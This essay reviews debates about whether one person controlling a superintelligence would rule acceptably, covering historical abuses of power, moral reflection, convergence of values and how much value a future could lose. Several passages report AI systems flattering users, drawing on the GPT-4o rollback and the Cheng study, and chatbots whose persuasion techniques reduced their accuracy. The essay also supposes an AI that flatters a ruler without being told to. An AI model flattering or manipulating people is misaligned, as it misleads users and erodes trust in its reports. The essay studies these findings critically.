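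Herd has no direct evidence, since nobody has ever held superhuman power, so he tries to show that most past abuses of power had causes that a superintelligence would remove. One is ignorance. Herd estimates that under dictatorships, mismanaged famines killed at least ten times as many people as malice did. In the late 1950s, a party chief in the Soviet region of Ryazan promised Khrushchev that he would triple the region's meat production, and he had so many animals slaughtered that production collapsed. Mao had people kill sparrows to protect the grain, but the sparrows had also been eating insects, which then multiplied.

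The other cause is greed. Herd's example is late Russian serfdom, in which nobles could have eased their serfs' lives by giving up some income, but mostly didn't. He finds little sign that they enjoyed the suffering, and says that some of the worst treatment came when nobles close to ruin demanded more from their serfs. He concludes that the nobles gave their serfs' welfare a small positive weight, which would be enough for them to treat their serfs well if resources were abundant.

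The evidence about serfdom is thin, since Herd says everything he knows about the period came from asking AI models. Serfdom is still a good example, because most nobles inherited their serfs and did not have to be ruthless to get them. But some nobles were sadists. In 1768 a Russian court found the rich widow Darya Saltykova guilty of killing 38 of her serfs, though she had no economic reason to kill them. Officials had ignored complaints about her for years.

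Ignorance was sometimes deliberate. In 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policies that were causing the famine. Mao dismissed him for it and continued the policies, and the following year was the deadliest. Peng's criticism gave Mao roughly what Herd expects a superintelligence to provide. Herd could answer that Mao saw Peng as a rival, which an obedient machine would not be.

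### The size of the gap

cousin_it thinks history shows something simpler, which is that subjects fare worse when their ruler has more power over them. His main evidence is how differently Leopold II treated the Belgians and the Congolese.

But the profits from rubber could explain that difference as well as the gap in power does, and so could racism, since Leopold and most Europeans of his time considered Africans inferior. Native Americans look like better evidence for cousin_it's view, because nobody needed their labour. Herd correctly replies that settlers wanted their land, so neither example shows what powerful people do to those who have nothing they want. His reply also shows how many things a person can have that others want. A ruler with whole galaxies to use would hardly need the Earth, but he might still want it because he was attached to it.

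If Herd is right, rulers should become gentler as they become more secure. Stalin is hard to reconcile with this, because by 1937 he had defeated every serious rival in the party, and over the next two years his police shot some 680,000 people. Herd can reply that Stalin still feared plots and a coming war. That may be true, but then a ruler's gentleness depends on feeling safe, and a suspicious ruler may never feel safe. Robespierre fits Herd's view better. He argued for abolishing the death penalty in 1791, but helped direct the Terror two years later, when France was at war and his enemies wanted him dead.

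### Comfort and status

Herd's critics also doubt that security would improve anyone. One argues that comfort breeds complacency. People usually grow morally because something has gone wrong in their lives, this critic says, but they try to distract themselves first, and a superintelligence could keep a ruler distracted forever. The critic compares the ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and meets no difficulty unless he requests one.

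The critic reads Herd as assuming that each day there is a small chance the ruler will ask for help becoming wiser. If that chance were one in 10,000, he would be 97 percent likely to ask within a century. But he might first ask the machine for some other change to his mind, after which he would never want to become wiser. If the daily chance of that were one in 1,000, he would have only a 9 percent chance of asking for wisdom first. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the calculation shows only that unlimited time does not guarantee improvement when some mistakes are permanent. Herd replies with the weaker version of premise 3, in which power only has to do no harm.

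Another critic points out that many people today are physically safe but still worry about what others think of them. A dictator would have the same worry, and might reshape the culture so that people kept admiring him. Herd agrees, but thinks this pressure is much milder than the fear of torture. He adds that the easiest way to be admired is to make people's lives go well, and that a competent AI would tell the ruler so. This is probably true for a ruler who wants people to have good reasons to admire him, though Herd admits that another ruler might have the AI rewire people to admire him.

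### Advisers who flatter

Much of Herd's case therefore depends on the ruler hearing the truth, but cousin_it expects the ruler to choose an AI that won't tell it to him. Rulers have always wanted yes-men, cousin_it says, citing the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict what the government does. A ruler with a flattering AI could drift into a world where other people seemed less and less important or real. The Anthropic example is weaker than the argument, because someone can refuse to let an AI veto his orders and still want accurate information from it.

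Herd replies that a superintelligence is unlikely to flatter anyone by accident, because it has to distinguish what is true from what is pleasant in order to invent things and plan well. The ruler would therefore have to ask for flattery. Ordinary self-deception works because people don't notice themselves doing it, but a ruler who had told his machine to soften its criticism would remember giving the order. Herd concedes that some rulers would give the order anyway, since people tend to avoid anyone who raises painful questions.

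This answer treats knowing the truth and telling it as the same thing. A courtier can know that the war is going badly and still congratulate the king. AI systems also learn to flatter, because developers train them partly on users' ratings and users like agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and said the company had relied too much on short-term feedback from users.

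Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading AI models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted that model more.

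Developers have since replaced those models, and Herd expects flattery to fade as systems get better at checking their own reasoning. But even if it does, his argument still has a problem, because the participants hadn't asked for flattery and mistook it for good advice. An AI that had learned from a ruler's approval might flatter him without being told to, so he might never give the order that Herd thinks he would remember.

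He could protect himself by telling the machine on his first day to contradict him whenever he is wrong and to ignore any later order to stop. Herd doubts that a person with secure power would do this, because it would limit his freedom.

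## What people would want after long reflection

A ruler who refuses to bind himself can still change his mind, and Herd's argument relies on this. Herd expects the distant future to depend less on what the ruler wants on his first day than on what he wants after decades or centuries of secure reflection, advised by an honest superintelligence and criticised by other people. Some rulers may never choose to reflect, and premise 3 also requires that those who do end up at least as kind as they were before.

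Reflection could improve someone's values by correcting his beliefs, widening his sympathy or exposing contradictions. Carlsmith illustrates each with an imaginary person. One man wants his puppy to be happy, but would stop caring if he learned that it was a simple robot that felt nothing. Another knows that the $10,000 he is about to spend on a grand piano could save several people from malaria, and he would give the money away if he imagined those people more vividly. A third holds three inconsistent beliefs: that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy such a suit instead of paying to save a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ morally.

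Suppose a man believes that he must save a child drowning nearby, that distance makes no moral difference, and that he needn't donate to save children far away. He could become consistent without becoming kinder. He could start donating, decide that distance matters, or conclude that he may let the nearby child drown. He only has to give up one of these views, and he will probably keep whatever he cares about most. Herd accepts a version of this point. He thinks secure contemplation makes a person's values more coherent, which is very good or very bad depending on whether those values are good on balance.

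### Herd's prediction

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Herd predicts that most people would end up near "libertarian utilitarianism". Utilitarians want as much total wellbeing as possible. Herd expects that a ruler who had reflected would promote everyone else's freedom and wellbeing, but keep ample resources for himself and his own projects. Herd bases this on the drives he thinks most humans share, and he doesn't claim that libertarian utilitarianism is an objective moral truth.

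Herd doubts that anyone can hold a grudge for centuries. He also finds it hard to believe that a ruler would fill the universe with suburbs, or keep the Earth in conservative stasis, and never think of anything better. The ruler would hear people call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and Herd thinks the ruler would almost certainly ask his AI whether they had a point.

A critic replies that Herd assumes other people think like him. The critic says most people care much less about being correct and coherent than about other things. He compares Herd's confidence that a ruler would tire of a dull future to a Christian's confidence that nobody could live forever without turning to God. The ruler's conclusions might also depend on which AI advised him. One AI might keep pointing out contradictions in what he said, while another might tell him, correctly, that he would be happier as a Confucian or a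 Scientologist.

The critic seems right that Herd's prediction is too specific. But an acceptable future requires much less agreement. A Confucian, a Christian and a utilitarian could all want everyone alive to be healthy, prosperous and safe, even if they disagreed about nearly everything else. They would have more trouble agreeing on a near-best future.

### Agreement about means

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* whether most people with power would come to understand what makes a future good and want to bring it about. MacAskill writes in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that a surprising number of people expect this, including some who doubt that moral truths exist. These people think that even a world under one ruler would have quite a good chance of a near-best future.

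The opposing argument starts from the claim that today's agreement is weak evidence that people would agree after long reflection. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any goal. A hedonist thinks a good life is one full of pleasure, while someone else might think it is one in which people get what they want. Both would cure malaria. With advanced technology, however, the hedonist might turn people into beings who feel undifferentiated bliss and want hardly anything, which the other would regard as a disaster. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to work through the improvements they agree on and eventually reach a point where one side's ideal future rules out the other's.

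People have done very little moral reflection so far, so their values could move much further apart as they reflect more. Similarly, two people who walk from the same spot in directions that differ by five degrees will be less than a metre apart after 10 metres but almost nine miles apart after 100 miles. Future people might diverge even faster, because they could redesign their own minds and consult AI advisers with different training and personalities.

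The comparison to walkers assumes that moral reflection doesn't draw people toward the same conclusions. If it does, people who start with different values will still end up agreeing. Whether it does depends partly on what morality is.

### If there is a moral truth, and if there isn't

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes, much as claims about the Moon are. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover the moral truth and explain it to everyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Nick Bostrom, who compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they are barely capable of philosophy at all. A mind better suited to philosophy might settle questions that humans have failed to settle for millennia.

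MacAskill and Moorhouse think moral realism makes agreement more likely but could make people less willing to act on what they agree on. A moral truth that doesn't depend on what humans want may be very different from what they want, so it would probably seem strange or even alien to most of them. Some philosophers hold that you can't sincerely believe an act is wrong without becoming at least a little less inclined to do it. If so, people who like their lives as they are might avoid learning the truth, just as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. Other philosophers think you can believe an act is wrong and be no less inclined to do it. In that case, people might learn the truth and ignore it, just as many people agree that they ought to give more to charity but don't.

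One kind of realism is more encouraging. If goodness is a quality of certain experiences, and having those experiences tends to convince people that the experiences are good, then people might be drawn to the truth by pursuing their own happiness. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this idea has some merit. But the best experiences might require a mind so different that a person couldn't have them and remain the same person.

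Suppose instead that realism is false, and that what is good, for each person, is whatever they would want after reflecting in the way they think best. Two people might both become utilitarians who care only about pleasure. To agree on a near-best future, they would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including many that nobody has ever had. They could also disagree about how to reflect, for example about how much to trust an intuition that conflicts with a simple theory. If they had to agree on 20 such questions, with an independent 90 percent chance of agreeing on each, they would have only about a 12 percent chance of agreeing on all of them.

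That calculation assumes that any disagreement would prevent a good outcome. MacAskill and Moorhouse believe something close to this about near-best futures, although how much value a disagreement would destroy is a separate question. But a future can still be acceptable despite some disagreement.

Many optimists hope that humans would converge with one another even if aliens and AI systems would not. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is less likely than either broad convergence or almost none. They think the preferences humans share are too vague to lead everyone to want exactly the same things. Anything that could, such as an overwhelmingly good argument, would probably persuade many non-human minds too.

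If few people would find the right view, a single ruler probably wouldn't be one of them. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that the chance of a near-best future is highest when between 10,000 and a million people hold power, assuming they differ as much as people chosen at random. The estimate leaves out other objections to concentrated power, such as its unfairness.

Values could also converge without anyone changing their mind. Altruists may save more than selfish people, because money they invest now can help more people later. If two families start with equal wealth and earn 5 percent a year, one that reinvests all its earnings will be about 11 times as rich after a century as one that reinvests half. But a patient person can also be selfish or fanatical, and a century may be too long if people make the most important decisions soon after superintelligence arrives.

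### Wanting what is good, whatever it turns out to be

Wanting to do good can mean different things. Alice may want to help the poor and believe that this is the best thing she can do, but not want to switch if she learns that something else would be better. Or she may want to do whatever is best, in which case she would change her plans if she found she was mistaken. Philosophers call this second desire wanting the good *de dicto*. The kind of convergence that MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind requires it, and they doubt that many people have it.

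Most people would buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspected that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they could no longer justify putting their partner's interests ahead of a stranger's. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people would find the idea of an ideally reflective self confusing, expect that self to agree with them already, or regard it as an alien they did not want to obey.

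Others might welcome reflection only within limits. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their worldview, and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is wrong. A ruler might also be unable to follow the arguments that would persuade his wiser self. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. People might also reject any moral conclusion that seemed weird to them, and so lock in something mediocre, a worry raised on a Forethought podcast.

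People also disagree about whether moral questions have right answers. Psychologists have found that Americans tend to treat the wrongness of robbing a bank as a fact that holds for everyone, but not the wrongness of abortion or euthanasia. Someone who thinks a question has no right answer has little reason to spend a long time looking for one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are giving their impression of people here and don't cite a survey. They may well be right, but this is a smaller problem for an acceptable future than for a near-best one. If Alice wants to help the poor, her refusal to give that up because of a clever argument is a safeguard. Moorhouse, answering readers in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, describes a similar outlook. Someone might be satisfied if his own part of the universe went the way he wanted and nothing morally repugnant happened elsewhere, even if people elsewhere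 didn't share his values.

### Obeying the stranger you might become

Many optimists assume that each person has a definite set of values that ideal reflection would reveal. Carlsmith has been attracted to this view, but he doubts that any way of reflecting has the authority to settle what a person values.

Someone who knew every relevant fact would need a mind quite unlike a human one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy that wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in intricate patterns. It can't explain the appeal to him, but it insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculously serious mistake. He has no obvious way to tell whether it has discovered something precious or gone wrong.

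On this view, the conclusions of the right kind of reflection determine what is valuable for a person, so he can't check a process of reflection by comparing its conclusion with a separate moral truth. He needs another way to decide which kind is right. If he relies on his present preferences, those may conflict or be mistaken. If he relies on the preferences he would have after ideal reflection, his reasoning is circular, like that of a group that tries to choose the best voting system by a vote held under the best voting system. Asking whether he would endorse the process afterwards doesn't help, since a man brainwashed into valuing only paperclips might be grateful for the brainwashing.

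Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no lies or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether reading the book is part of reflecting well. Before reading it, he may see the change in values as brainwashing, but afterwards he would see it as an insight. Even if he intends to read every book eventually, the order could determine what he ends up valuing.

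Carlsmith thinks that hardly any of his possible selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, and that many of them may agree on quite a lot. An optimist could hope that this agreement includes wanting other people to live well. But a ruler would still have to decide how far to trust his own possible selves, and that would depend on his existing character. A kind ruler, for example, might reasonably reject a wiser self who told him to replace humanity with mirrors.

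### Moral beliefs as moves in a status contest

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, doubts that people would reflect well. He writes in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that the vast majority of people don't care about working out what they ought to do through careful philosophical reasoning, and are playing status games instead. People may hold a moral belief mainly because their group admires those who hold it. That would help explain why moral codes differ so much between communities, and why people sometimes abandon a cause without hearing a new argument against it.

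A ruler with no rivals might lose interest in status and start thinking carefully for the first time. But if he had cared about moral questions mainly for the status they brought him, having no rivals wouldn't make him more interested in them.

It is hard to tell how often Dai is right, because someone who seeks status by seeming thoughtful behaves much like someone who is thoughtful. People can also gain status by reasoning well, as scientists sometimes do. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, an interview with Dai, discusses whether well-designed institutions could be enough for a good future even if people never agree about philosophy.

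### What happens when people do reflect

Researchers can't observe people reflecting for a thousand years, but they have studied people who reflected for an hour, a weekend or a career. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, questions experts and discusses policies in small groups with a moderator. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin et al., 2021) reports on more than 500 American voters who did this over a long weekend in 2019. Support among Republicans for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the US legally fell from 79 to 40 percent, and support among Democrats for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell from 62 to 21 percent.

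These are large changes for one weekend, and they narrowed the gap between the parties on both questions. But the participants were discussing policies, so many may have changed their minds about what would work rather than what they ultimately wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect agreement about what would work not to last. Deliberation doesn't reliably bring people's views closer together, either. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, examined 21 deliberative polls and found no strong or routine tendency for members of a discussion group to converge.

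A study of university students is closer to a test of moral reflection. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 philosophy students to read an article on the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity, then discuss it for 50 minutes. Afterwards, 43 percent of the students who had discussed eating meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of those who had discussed charity. They also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that included meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group.

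This is good evidence that reflection can widen people's moral circles and change what they do, even when they have to give something up. It is weaker evidence that their views would converge. More than half the students who studied the ethics of eating meat still did not agree that eating factory-farmed meat was wrong. The study also doesn't show whether students responded to the argument, the discussion or their teacher's apparent opinion.

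Professional ethicists spend much longer than most people reflecting on moral questions. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed American professors on a range of moral issues and compared their answers with their behavior. Sixty percent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19 percent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 percent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45 percent of professors outside philosophy, and the difference was not statistically significant. The ethicists behaved no better overall on the other measures, such as voting, replying to students' emails and keeping in touch with their mothers. Schönegger and Wagner (2019) found much the same among professors in German-speaking countries, except that the ethicists there did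 report eating less meat.

People choose to become ethicists, so we can't tell how they would have behaved without the reflection. The gap between their moral opinions and what they eat may also matter less under abundance. Their disagreements are a bigger problem than their behaviour for anyone who expects reflection to make values converge. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, each of the three main families of ethical theory attracted roughly a third of respondents. About 62 percent favoured moral realism and 26 percent opposed it. An optimist can reply, using Bostrom's comparison with dogs, that disagreement among minds that are bad at philosophy is weak evidence about whether better ones would disagree.

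Arguments can also make people more generous, though many don't. In 2020 Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman held a contest to find a philosophical argument that would persuade people to donate to charity. Participants had a 10 percent chance of winning $10 and could promise part of it to charity. Those who read no argument promised $2.58 on average, while those who read the winning argument, about people in poor countries going blind from a treatable disease, promised $3.98. Earlier experiments by Schwitzgebel and Christopher McVey had found that stories about people in need worked better than abstract arguments. This fits the idea that reflection works partly by extending sympathy, but a vivid story can also arouse sympathy for one side of a conflict and anger at the other.

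AI may help people deliberate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, asked small groups in Britain for their opinions on divisive questions. A language model drafted a statement that it predicted the whole group would support, then revised it after members criticised it. Members preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about 8 percentage points. However, finding wording that everyone can accept is closer to compromise than to discovering shared values. People may also be reluctant to take part. In a German survey experiment, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) found that people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it.

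A ruler who spent centuries talking with an AI would face a practical version of Carlsmith's problem with the novel. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with chatbots. The techniques that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. If the ruler noticed that his values had changed, he couldn't tell from the change alone whether the AI had taught him something or manipulated him.

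## How much value an acceptable future could still lose

Suppose the ruler reflects honestly, stays kind, and gives everyone alive a long, free and comfortable life. Premise 5 is then true if the standard is an acceptable future, but that future could still fall far short of a near-best one.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives, on Earth or beyond it. They can do almost anything they like as long as they don't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even this future could miss most of the available value because of a single moral error that nobody corrects.

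Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value with gambles. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. If you think some future is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best future and extinction otherwise, its value is p. Anyone who puts common-sense utopia below 0.5 must therefore think that a coin toss between the best future and extinction is better than common-sense utopia for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this doesn't seem obvious. They add that someone could consider the gamble better and still think it wrong to take with other people's lives.

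### Errors that nobody notices

Contented people could fail to notice moral errors. If engineers create vast numbers of digital minds, people might own them as they own software today, and the minds might live much worse lives than they could have. But no policy toward these minds is safe on every reasonable moral view. If they had full voting rights, they could multiply quickly and outvote everyone else, which would be a catastrophe if human values have some special importance.

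A liberal society might also ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural, much as most countries ban recreational drugs. Or it might fill the universe with copies of one excellent life, which would lose nearly all the achievable value if variety matters.

Impatience could do as much damage. Suppose a ruler gives each year 2 percent less weight than the year before. He would accept a benefit next year even if it caused a loss half as large in every year from 2300 onwards. If civilisation lasts a million years, the losses add up to about half a million times the benefit.

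Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many people already think the world contains a flaw this serious. Opponents of abortion count more than 70 million killings a year. Socialists think the world is built on exploitation, and many religious people believe that most of humanity follows the wrong faith. They can't all be right, but each group thinks a rich and fairly free society can get something enormously important wrong.

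### Ten factors at 80 percent

A single flaw can do great harm if the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety. Suppose there are ten factors, each scored from 0 to 100 percent of its best possible level. If each reaches 80 percent, multiplying the scores gives about 11 percent of the maximum value. If value is instead the average of the scores, it stays at 80 percent.

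| Scores on the ten factors | Value if they multiply | Value if they add |
|---|---|---|
| All at 95% | 60% | 95% |
| All at 80% | 11% | 80% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 10% | 10% | 91% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 0% | 90% |

Multiplying the factors in a future's value is right when one factor determines how much the others are worth. Yudkowsky's example of a future with great discoveries but nobody conscious to enjoy them is a clear case, at least if only conscious lives have value. The number of lives and their average quality also multiply, because even a trillion lives add nothing if their average value is zero.

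Adding is right when the value of each good doesn't depend on the others. A world without music would lose something, but friendship would be worth just as much there. Most human lives seem to fall between the two models. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that someone with chronic pain whose life is otherwise superb may be closer in wellbeing to an average person than to the luckiest people, which would be a large loss but far from a total one.

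The loss also depends on how far an error spreads. If a tenth of all settlements make a ruinous mistake, the future loses about a tenth of its value, but if they all make it, the future loses nearly everything. A single ruler who sets one policy for the whole universe is more likely to repeat his mistakes everywhere.

In a toy model in the *Better Futures* collection, MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply five factors, each drawn at random with every value from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. The average future achieves about 3 percent of the maximum value, and only one in a thousand achieves more than about 48 percent. The model treats the factors as independent, but a society wise enough to get one right may be more likely to get the others right. If all five factors were always equal, the average would rise to about 17 percent. The model also leaves out deliberate efforts to make the future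 as good as possible. It illustrates how large losses could arise but is not evidence that they will.

### Whether more is always better

The size of the loss also depends on whether value keeps rising with resources. Linear views, such as utilitarianism, hold that value rises in proportion to well-used resources, without limit. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on these views an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and left the rest empty would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

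A civilization that settled every galaxy could still miss out on much of the value it could have created, because some uses of resources may produce far more value than others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt he meant it literally, but they think minds unlike ours might have experiences far better than any human has had. If so, a universe full of ordinary happy people would be far less valuable than the best future we could achieve.

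On a bounded view, once enough people live well, adding more makes little difference to total value, so a common-sense utopia might already achieve most of what was possible. Many people would find this more natural than a linear view. Linear views also have the strange implication that a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia in our solar system.

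But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that few bounded views make the target easy to hit. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and alien civilisations are common, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, any smooth curve is almost straight, so in practice value would again rise in proportion to humanity's resources.

The limit could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. A future's value then depends on how we combine good and bad. Suppose x star systems of flourishing people have a value of x/(1 + x), so one system achieves 50 percent of the maximum and nine achieve 90 percent. Now suppose people settle all 10²² stars within reach, and one system contains only misery. That is the same share as four millionths of a cent out of today's world wealth of about $400 trillion. If we subtract the misery from the happiness before applying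 the formula, the future scores almost 100 percent. If we apply the formula to each separately and then subtract, the happiness scores almost 100 percent and the misery 50 percent, so the future scores only about 50 percent.

Subtracting the bad from the good first therefore makes a near-best future much easier to reach, but it has an odd result. If millions of galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by galaxies of happiness, together they would be worth no more than extinction, yet adding one pleasant star system would raise the total to 50 percent. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that views on which a near-best future is easy to reach are probably wrong.

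MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion seems too strong. They reject the forgiving views partly for having strange implications, but linear views have strange implications too. They also consider only moral views that can assign a number to every future, though they concede that most people's values probably don't do this.

Someone unsure which view is right could average a future's value across the views. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, common-sense utopia is worth 0.01 percent of the best future on an unbounded view and 80 percent on each of two bounded views. With equal confidence in all three, the average is about 53 percent. This assumes that the gap in value between extinction and the best future is equally large on each view. They think the fairest methods of comparing the views treat the gap as larger on the unbounded view, which would lower the average.

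### "A world of happy people is not a failure"

An ordinary reader may find it absurd to rate a world of a hundred billion free and very happy people lower because they left other galaxies empty. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a position like this "easygoing liberalism". Someone who holds it wants people to live the lives they choose and doesn't much mind what they choose.

The easygoing liberal can add that the loss has no victims, because the people who might have lived in other galaxies never exist. Philosophers disagree about whether failing to create a happy person is a loss at all, and a reader who thinks it isn't can reject the largest numbers in the argument. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves accept that a future with a low score could be wonderful in absolute terms.

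They answer that people tend to imagine they would be satisfied if they got the next thing they want, then raise their expectations once they have it. The inhabitants of common-sense utopia might likewise come to find our idea of perfection lacking. This is a reason to doubt our sense of how good a future could be, but it doesn't show that a happy world would be bad.

The reader's reply is persuasive about empty galaxies and undiscovered pleasures, but it fails for errors that harm someone. If the comfort of a hundred billion people depends on the suffering of a trillion digital workers, the future isn't even acceptable, however content its citizens are. Common-sense utopia avoids this problem only because its description rules out such suffering.

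### Dividing the galaxies

People who disagree about the best future may not have to settle the question. In a moral trade, each side gives up something it cares little about in return for something it thinks important. For example, Annie might stop littering if Bob starts recycling, and both would think the world had improved.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes how people with different values could divide up space. If most people want common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach. The majority would get nearly everything it wants, and the minority would give up only one galaxy in 20 billion. Even a small minority might get this deal, because it could offer the majority things the majority values more, such as resources that are close to home or available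 sooner. A superintelligence might also make contracts that nobody could break.

Trade works less well between two groups with linear views. If each wants every galaxy for a different purpose, a gain for one is usually a loss for the other. They might find a use that satisfies both, such as a society whose members are blissful and wise. But two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have little to offer each other, even though their values look similar.

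Altruists might also face many rivals for distant galaxies, since some selfish wants never run out. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if one person in a thousand is altruistic in the relevant sense, altruists will make up about one in a hundred of those with linear wants, meaning people who value each additional galaxy as much as the last. If everyone in that group has equal wealth, altruists can claim only about 1 percent of what the group divides. They may do better by striking a deal early, before others have satisfied their ordinary wants and started to want galaxies.

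### Threats

The ability to bargain also makes threats possible. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to torture vast numbers of them unless Bob hands over his galaxies. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the result is terrible. If he gives in, she uses his galaxies for things he thinks are worthless. Either way, Bob would probably prefer a world without Alice to one in which he can trade with her.

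Even if only a few threats are carried out, the harm could outweigh all the gains from trade. Suppose people use 99 percent of resources as well as possible and 1 percent to carry out the worst possible threats. If suffering and happiness count equally, the future achieves 98 percent of its potential value. If suffering counts ten times as much, it achieves 89 percent. If suffering counts a hundred times as much, the total is −1 percent, slightly worse than extinction. MacAskill estimates that suffering should count roughly four to ten times as much, so on his view threats on this scale would reduce the future's value but leave most of it intact.

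Laws against blackmail might help, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that everyone would agree on what counts as a threat. They also say they haven't studied the problem in depth and that researchers publish little about it because publicity could make threats more likely.

A single ruler without rivals would face no threats from other people, but he would also have nobody to trade with. Minority views would then shape the future only if he chose to give them a share.

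### From under 1 percent to between 5 and 10

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it might be. He later raised this to nearly 10 percent and then, after more analysis, settled on 5 to 10 percent.

He became more optimistic because a narrow target can be easy to hit if people aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers try to build them. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people will converge on the right values, but they think some might, and that those people could get much of what they want through trade. The estimate is a personal judgement, and they don't say exactly which considerations brought it back down from 10 percent, though they see concentrated power, bad collective decisions and threats as major obstacles.

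Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of survival, and a surviving future is worth 10 percent of the best one. The expected value is then 8 percent of the best future's. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 10 percent, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 percent. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing every risk. MacAskill is less sure that anyone can bring about such improvements, and he considers this the strongest argument against prioritizing them.

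The estimate is little help in judging whether premise 5 holds at the lower bar. An average of 10 percent could mean that every surviving future is a pleasant world that stays small, or that one in ten is close to the best possible and the other nine are worth no more than extinction.

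## Whether one ordinary person with a superintelligence would rule acceptably

The optimistic case is hardest to defend when one person holds all the power, because nobody else's goodwill can make up for any that person lacks. Herd and cousin_it debated this case, and a similar one with a handful of rulers, in 2026. They privately exchanged about ten rounds of drafts over about a month and published when both were ready to stop revising, although they still disagreed.

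This method makes each side answer the other's best points before anyone else reads them, but it also hides what each man conceded along the way. Herd later said he realised while revising that they were partly arguing about different things. cousin_it was mainly warning against putting an elite in charge, while Herd was mainly warning against giving everyone an AI that could take over the world.

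### Where each of them ended up

cousin_it thinks that an AI-assisted overlord would be new in degree but not in kind, so the way past rulers treated powerless subjects is a fair guide. He adds that even a ruler who meant well could force his ideology on everyone, for example by ordering conversion therapy for gay people or trying to create a New Soviet Man. He also expects competition between overlords to favour the least generous, and would rather have many AIs with many owners.

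Herd thinks most people wish others well on balance, and that secure power would probably improve them. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, he gives a 90 to 99 percent chance of good to very good outcomes if one powerful person gained control of a superintelligence and kept it for as long as they wanted. He puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1 to 10 percent if that person is one of those most likely to gain control.

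These figures are Herd's guesses, and there have been no superintelligent dictatorships to check them against. He says he has spent limited time on the topic and that his guesses are unreliable. The figures also leave at most 9 percent for everything between good and horrible, which seems low given how many mediocre futures he lists. Even if they are right, they may not be reassuring. At a 10 percent risk, the average outcome is bad if the horrible future is more than nine times as bad as the good one is good, and at a 1 percent risk that threshold rises to 99 times.

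Herd calls a future good if the total approval of those living in it is high and many of the most thoughtful people alive today would approve too. Total approval can be high while a minority suffers, so a future could be good by his definition without being acceptable, though today's thoughtful people would presumably object to the worst cases.

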